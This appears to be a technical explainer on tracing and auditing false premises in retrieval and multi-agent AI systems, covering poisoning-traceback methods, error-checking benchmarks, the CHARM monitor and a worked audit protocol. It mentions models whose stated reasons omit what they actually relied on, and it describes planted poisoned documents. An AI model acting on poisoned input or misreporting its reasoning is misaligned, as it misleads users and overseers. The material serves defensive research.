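| List of facts outside the weights | Edited facts from the model's other knowledge | Several model calls and a search for each question | The list contains a falsehood, or the model skips a hop when it splits the question |
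| Recorded reasons | Conclusions that rest on a premise from those that don't | A complete record of every inference, and new runs after a withdrawal | The model's stated reasons leave out what it actually relied on |
| Separate answers and a vote | Each source's influence from the others' | 1.16 to 3.65 times the response time for RobustRAG | A hop has too few sound, independent sources |
| Screening between agents | Unchecked claims from the next agent's prompt | 1.7 to 4.5 times the tokens of self-reflection per successful run | The verifier lacks the facts, or the record already contains a falsehood |

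## How to audit the reach of a false premise

Each of these designs can let a falsehood through, so anyone running such a system needs to measure how far it spreads. In a forward audit, they change a premise and check which conclusions change with it. In a backward audit, they start from a wrong answer and look for its source. In an internal audit, they examine the model's hidden states for signs that it represents a claim as true or false.

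### Changing one premise and rerunning

Suppose a team of agents plans a trip to Messi's next home match. In a forward audit, the auditor replaces the true statement about his club with a tracer, such as "Messi plays for Bayern Munich", reruns the task, and counts the conclusions that change at each hop. A conclusion relies on a premise if removing the premise would overturn it. If the team books a hotel in Munich with the tracer and in Miami without it, the booking relies on the statement about the club.

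Models choose their words partly at random, so some conclusions will change for reasons unrelated to the tracer. The auditor therefore also has to rerun the unchanged task. If the hotel changes in one of ten runs of the unchanged task and in seven of ten runs with the tracer, the tracer probably accounts for about six of those seven changes.

Removing premises one at a time can miss a false premise's influence on a conclusion that has two supports. In the earlier weekend plan, the late meeting would still justify the hotel booking without the false claim about Messi, so the audit would find no reliance on that claim. But if someone later cancels the meeting, the false claim becomes the only reason for the booking. Removing premises in pairs would reveal that the booking depends on these two premises, though a system with 100 premises has 4,950 pairs.

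The tracer also has to enter the system where real false data would, because a model such as GPT-5.1 may reject false data in its prompt but accept the same data from a query tool.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

A forward audit covers only the premises that somebody thought to change. When a user has found a wrong answer, the auditor can work backwards from it, and a provenance record makes this fairly easy. In the Boeing report, the record would link the sentence about supply chains to the 8.3% rise, the rise to the cost figure of $71.2 billion, and that figure to a message from the Researcher that cites no filing.

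Many systems keep no such record. For retrieval systems, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a method, RAGForensics, that looks for the responsible documents after a user reports a question and its wrong answer:

1. Retrieve the five documents that best match the question.
2. Ask a model about each document separately: does it push towards the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true?
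3. Set aside the documents that do, and retrieve others to replace them.
4. Stop when five documents have passed.

The system then deletes the suspect premises and reruns the original question. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the error probably came from its weights.

On HotpotQA, RAGForensics correctly classified 97.4% to 98.2% of documents and missed at most 3.2% of the false ones. Asking the model which documents it had used was less reliable, missing at least 20% of the false documents in two of the three attacks. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much of the same team, reports that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the link between a document and the answer. Their newer method, RAGOrigin, also measures how closely each document matches the question and how much it raises the model's chance of giving the wrong answer.

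In the RAGForensics tests, the planted documents supported the final answer directly. A false premise several hops back is harder to find. In the Benjamin Harrison example, the false page about Messi's club doesn't mention Harrison, so RAGForensics would probably not flag it. It might instead flag the accurate page about Harrison's presidency, because that page supports the reported answer. An auditor could avoid this by tracing each answer in the chain separately, first Harrison, then 1892, then Liverpool. That requires a log of the agent's searches.

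*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing links between steps after a model has written its reasoning. It defines a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that a checker needs to verify that step.

A model first identifies each step's premises, then checks the step using only those premises. A program follows the links between steps and marks any sound step that depends on a faulty one. In the earlier pencil example, the total of 38 would be a new error, and the 9.5 pencils per child would be an inherited one.

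Using premise links helped most with inherited errors. In solutions to school mathematics problems that reached wrong answers, Llama 3.1 70B identified 12% of inherited errors when it read the whole solution and 57.5% when it used premise links. GPT-4o improved from 13.2% to 44.9%. However, Llama also marked more correct steps as errors, and its accuracy on correct steps fell from 96.8% to 88.8%. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview, and the researchers disagreed with its error labels in 5 of the 71 samples they checked.

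The links between steps that a model reconstructs may not match what produced the answer. An auditor can test a link by changing the earlier step and letting the model continue from there. If step 7 depends on step 3, changing step 3 should change step 7.

Backward audits also need somebody to notice a wrong answer, and a masked premise doesn't produce one. RAGOrigin, for example, leaves out cases in which the system answers correctly.

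### Reading the model's internal states

An internal audit could, in principle, find a false premise behind a correct answer. It might also help when a model's behaviour is ambiguous. For example, a model that outputs the claim that Messi plays for Bayern Munich may represent it as true or may just be following the prompt.

Linear probes are classifiers trained on statements that researchers have labelled true or false. The Jacobian lens doesn't need labelled statements. For each layer, researchers fit a linear map that approximates how that layer's hidden state affects the final layer's hidden state, and the model's output layer converts the result into words.

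Sutradhar and Roger counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared in the lens's output while a model wrote its answer. These words appeared often for the original Qwen3-8B when its prompt contained a false fact. For models trained on documents about one false fact, they appeared rarely for that fact but often for other falsehoods. The model trained to accept tagged facts treated false ones much like true ones. Where a model would normally have rejected the fact, the researchers had it read an answer that accepted the fact, so differences in the models' own wording don't explain the result.

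A low count of falsity words is weak evidence that a model believes a claim, because a model that isn't considering whether the claim is true might use few of them too. Probe scores can also shift for unrelated reasons. In the forum post on false facts, they shifted after training on mathematics problems.

Neither method measures reach by itself. A hidden state may contain the false club without affecting the next step, so the auditor would have to alter that state and see whether the conclusion changes. The hidden state also contains no record of which document or message supplied the claim. All of this requires access to the weights, which most users of closed models don't have.

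### How well checkers find errors

Most of these audits use a model as a checker at some point. BIG-Bench Mistake tests how well a model can do this by asking it to find the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, found that the models of the time generally struggled to locate mistakes but could often fix them once told where they were.

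Reasoning models have improved a great deal since then. Von Recum and colleagues report these scores for locating the first error. The two Qwen3 columns are versions of the same 30-billion-parameter model.

| Task | GPT-4 | o3 | Qwen3, no extended reasoning | Qwen3, extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 91.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 92.0% | 82.9% | 83.8% |
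| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 82.7% | 57.2% | 76.8% |
| Closing brackets in the right order | 17.1% | 88.7% | 15.2% | 38.1% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 64.3% | 2.8% | 50.8% |

Even o3, a model from 2025, missed more than a third of the first errors in word sorting. Extended reasoning barely changed Qwen3's performance in arithmetic but changed it enormously in sorting, so a checker's score on one kind of task is a poor guide to its score on another.

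Some of the high scores may come from solving the problem again instead of checking the steps. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that strong reasoning models often did this until the researchers told them to identify only incorrect steps. Solving the problem again wouldn't help a checker with Boeing's costs unless it had the filings.

Tracing a false premise requires finding the first error, which is harder than judging steps in general. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test on the actions of agents that use tools, the best model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but located the first error in only 65.8% of cases. The paper suggests that early mistakes cause so many later ones that the original is hard to pick out.

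In September 2026, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo tested whether model judges notice a bad step when the final answer is right (*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*). They made four altered versions of each of 720 correct mathematics solutions. Three models judged every version three times, and a model counted as accepting a version if it did so in at least two of its three judgments.

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 (35B) | R1-distill (8B) |
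|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed midway, right answer | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, right answer | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer substituted throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number midway had no measurable effect on acceptance. The judges may have treated some of these changes as typos, since the later steps still used the right value. The researchers did not check by hand how much each number mattered.

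The last row is closer to how a falsehood spreads because the reasoning agrees with the wrong answer. Two of the judges accepted these solutions more often than those with only the final answer changed, even though more of the working was wrong. A judge that favors solutions whose steps agree with the answer will tend to accept reasoning that follows from a false premise.

None of the three judges was a frontier model. But Taşaltı and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues in which frontier judges gave a flawless rating to up to half of the solutions that had the right answer but invalid reasoning. An auditor counting changed conclusions should therefore compare them with a fixed answer key where possible.

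### When most alarms are false

Another problem for a checker that runs continuously is that most of what it checks is sound. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) describes CHARM, a monitor for retrieval agents that combines three signals. A small model checks whether each stage's output follows from the retrieved evidence, a second program looks for shifts in meaning between stages, and a third looks for unexplained rises in the model's confidence. If the weighted total is high enough, CHARM halts the run.

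In tests with GPT-4o, CHARM caught 89.4% of planted errors at most one stage after they entered and raised false alarms on 5.3% of clean runs. Asking the model to review its own final answer caught 12.8% and raised false alarms on 14.5%.

Now suppose that 2% of an organisation's runs contain a corrupted premise. Out of 10,000 runs:

- 200 are corrupted, and CHARM flags 89.4% of them, or about 179.
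- 9,800 are clean, and CHARM flags 5.3% of them, or about 519.
- Of the 698 alarms, 179 are real, which is about 26%.

So about three in four alarms would be false, even though the detector catches nearly nine in ten corrupted runs. In the tests, about 98% of alarms were real because the researchers had corrupted roughly three-quarters of the runs. At CHARM's error rates, about 5.6% of runs must be corrupted for half the alarms to be real. An alarm from the self-review method would slightly lower the probability that a run is corrupted, to 1.8%.

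The check may still be useful even if only about a quarter of the runs it flags are corrupted. Staff would have to inspect 698 runs instead of 10,000, and the check would miss only about 21 corrupted runs. But a system that automatically halts every flagged run would stop 519 sound runs to catch 179 corrupted ones.

When Mishra added three plausible but false documents to each run, detection fell to 84.1% and false alarms rose to 7.8%. At the same 2% rate, the share of alarms that are real would drop further, to 18%.

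CHARM also flagged only 38 of 50 failures that occurred without a planted error, and four of those 38 contained unrelated mistakes rather than a spreading one. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave GPT-4o premise links. It identified 86.7% of steps correctly in school mathematics solutions with planted errors, but 65.2% in those with natural errors. Detection rates measured on planted errors are therefore probably higher than the rates in everyday use.

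Sending every alarm to a second checker with the same error rates would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 85%, but would miss another 19 corrupted runs. This assumes that the two checkers make independent mistakes, which the repeated checks in the financial-report experiment did not.

### A worked protocol

The following forward audit measures reach by hop. Its sizes are suggestions for a system that can answer tens of thousands of questions automatically.

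**Choose the premises.** Start with about 500 false statements and aim to keep 240. Divide them equally among claims that contradict recent events, specialist knowledge and basic knowledge, since models accept plausible falsehoods more readily than obvious ones. Pair each with a true statement of the same form and length, such as "Messi plays for Inter Miami".

**Write the questions.** For each premise, write four questions that depend on it, using one to four linked facts. Leave out any whose answer the premise doesn't settle. The false value should change the answer every time, which is why Bayern Munich makes a better tracer than Liverpool:

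| Linked facts | Question | True answer | Answer that follows from the tracer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which club does Messi play for? | Inter Miami | Bayern Munich |
| 2 | Which league does he play in? | Major League Soccer | Bundesliga |
| 3 | What is the capital of the country where his club plays? | Washington | Berlin |
| 4 | Which river runs through that capital? | Potomac | Spree |

The first question tests only whether the system accepts the premise, so it doesn't count towards reach. Each question has to make sense on its own, because the system should answer it in a new session.

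An auditor can measure over-reach by adding four questions whose answers don't depend on the false premise. Two should be about the same subject, such as Messi's mother and his birthplace, and two about a similar subject, such as another Argentine footballer. Knowledge edits mainly disturbed facts that the model represented similarly to the edited one, so questions about distant subjects could miss the damage.

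The auditor asks the model every question five times with no premise added, and keeps a premise only if the model answers each of its eight questions correctly at least four times. Otherwise, the audit would count errors the model makes anyway as effects of the tracer.

This filter removes every premise about events after the model's training data ends. An auditor can include such premises by supplying the true fact in the comparison runs and reporting those results separately.

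Limiting how often any one answer appears also helps. In the mathematics problems that von Recum and colleagues collected, the 20 most common answers made up more than half of all answers. Models could have scored well by guessing these, so the researchers kept at most 20 problems for each answer.

**The auditor asks three versions of each question**, five times each: one with no premise, one with the true premise and one with the false premise. For 240 premises, that makes 28,800 answers, on top of 20,000 for the filter.

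The first version, the question alone, is a control. It needs new runs because a model can pass the filter partly by luck. The version with the true premise shows how much added text affects answers even when the text is true. Both premises should appear where the system would normally receive such information, such as a user's message, a retrieved page or a tool's output.

For audits of written reasoning, Garcia also recommends recording where the text states an answer, since models may simply copy it, and testing corruption at every position in the chain.

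**Score the answers.** Sort each answer into one of four groups: the true answer with an explicit rejection of the premise, the true answer without that rejection, the false answer that follows from the premise, or anything else. Only the first group is good evidence of repair. Abstentions belong in the last group but should be counted separately.

Reach at each hop is the share of answers that are false under the false premise minus the share that are false under the true one. If the shares at three hops were 46% and 6%, reach would be 40 percentage points. Over-reach is the same difference, measured on the unrelated questions.

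**The audit should report its uncertainty.** In that example, the 95% interval would be roughly 7 points either side of the estimate for all 240 premises and 12 points for each group of 80. Five answers to one question are not independent, so the calculation should resample whole premises, keeping each premise's answers together.

A comparison between two hops should use the same premises for both. Suppose the majority answer is false at two hops but true at three for 40 premises, and the reverse for 20. If distance made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. This calculation is an exact McNemar test, which Taşaltı and colleagues used to compare versions of the same solution.

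An auditor with a smaller budget should cut repeated answers before cutting premises. Suppose half of all premises spread 90% of the time and the other half 10%. With 240 premises and one answer per premise, the 95% confidence interval for the average spread rate is ±6.3 percentage points. Collecting five answers per premise, or 1,200 in total, narrows it to ±5.3 points, while collecting one answer for each of 480 premises narrows it to ±4.5 points. Repeated answers are mainly useful for finding which premises spread consistently.

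A result of zero also needs an interval. If none of the 240 premises changed an unrelated answer, the true share could still be as high as about 1.2%.

### Auditable belief updates

An audit after the event would be much easier if the system recorded each change in the claims it accepts. Li, Wang and colleagues proposed keeping such records in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026). They use "belief" to mean a stored claim that guides what an agent does later, without implying that models believe things as people do.

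Each record would contain a belief's strength and uncertainty, the evidence for it, the source's reliability and a "vulnerability" score for how open the belief is to manipulation. A "cognitive firewall" would block a large, poorly supported change that exploits a vulnerable belief. Agreement between agents would count for less when they shared a source or seemed to be coordinating.

The evidence and source fields are the most useful part for tracing a false premise. An auditor could use them to follow a wrong conclusion back to a page or message, and they keep the claim separate from trust in whoever made it. The rule about agreement also covers the case where ten pages copy one report.

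The firewall targets manipulation, such as presenting a financial loss as an investment in one's identity, and looks less suited to ordinary falsehoods. A false entry in a company database could pass because it makes no emotional appeal and its source looks reliable. A language model would also write the records, and it might leave out what influenced a conclusion.

The published tests don't settle these doubts. In one, a prototype reduced unsafe responses to deceptive material from 67.9% to 8.2% of 1,013 cases, while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless ones. In another, agents chose an attacker's tool in 6.5% of 400 cases without the firewall and in none with it. Neither test tracked a false claim through later inferences or checked whether withdrawing one also removed its consequences. The paper's results on belief manipulation come from simulations in which the researchers assumed how beliefs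 would change.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that an extra layer may introduce errors and bring little benefit in short, harmless tasks. They also warn that the records could threaten users' mental privacy. A log of which beliefs are easiest to shift would help anyone trying to change them. A system built only to trace false premises could leave out the vulnerability score and keep the evidence and sources.

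The protocol above could test whether such records are accurate. An auditor would change one recorded belief, rerun the task and compare the conclusions that changed with those that list the belief as evidence. If a conclusion changed but didn't list the belief, the record would be missing a link.
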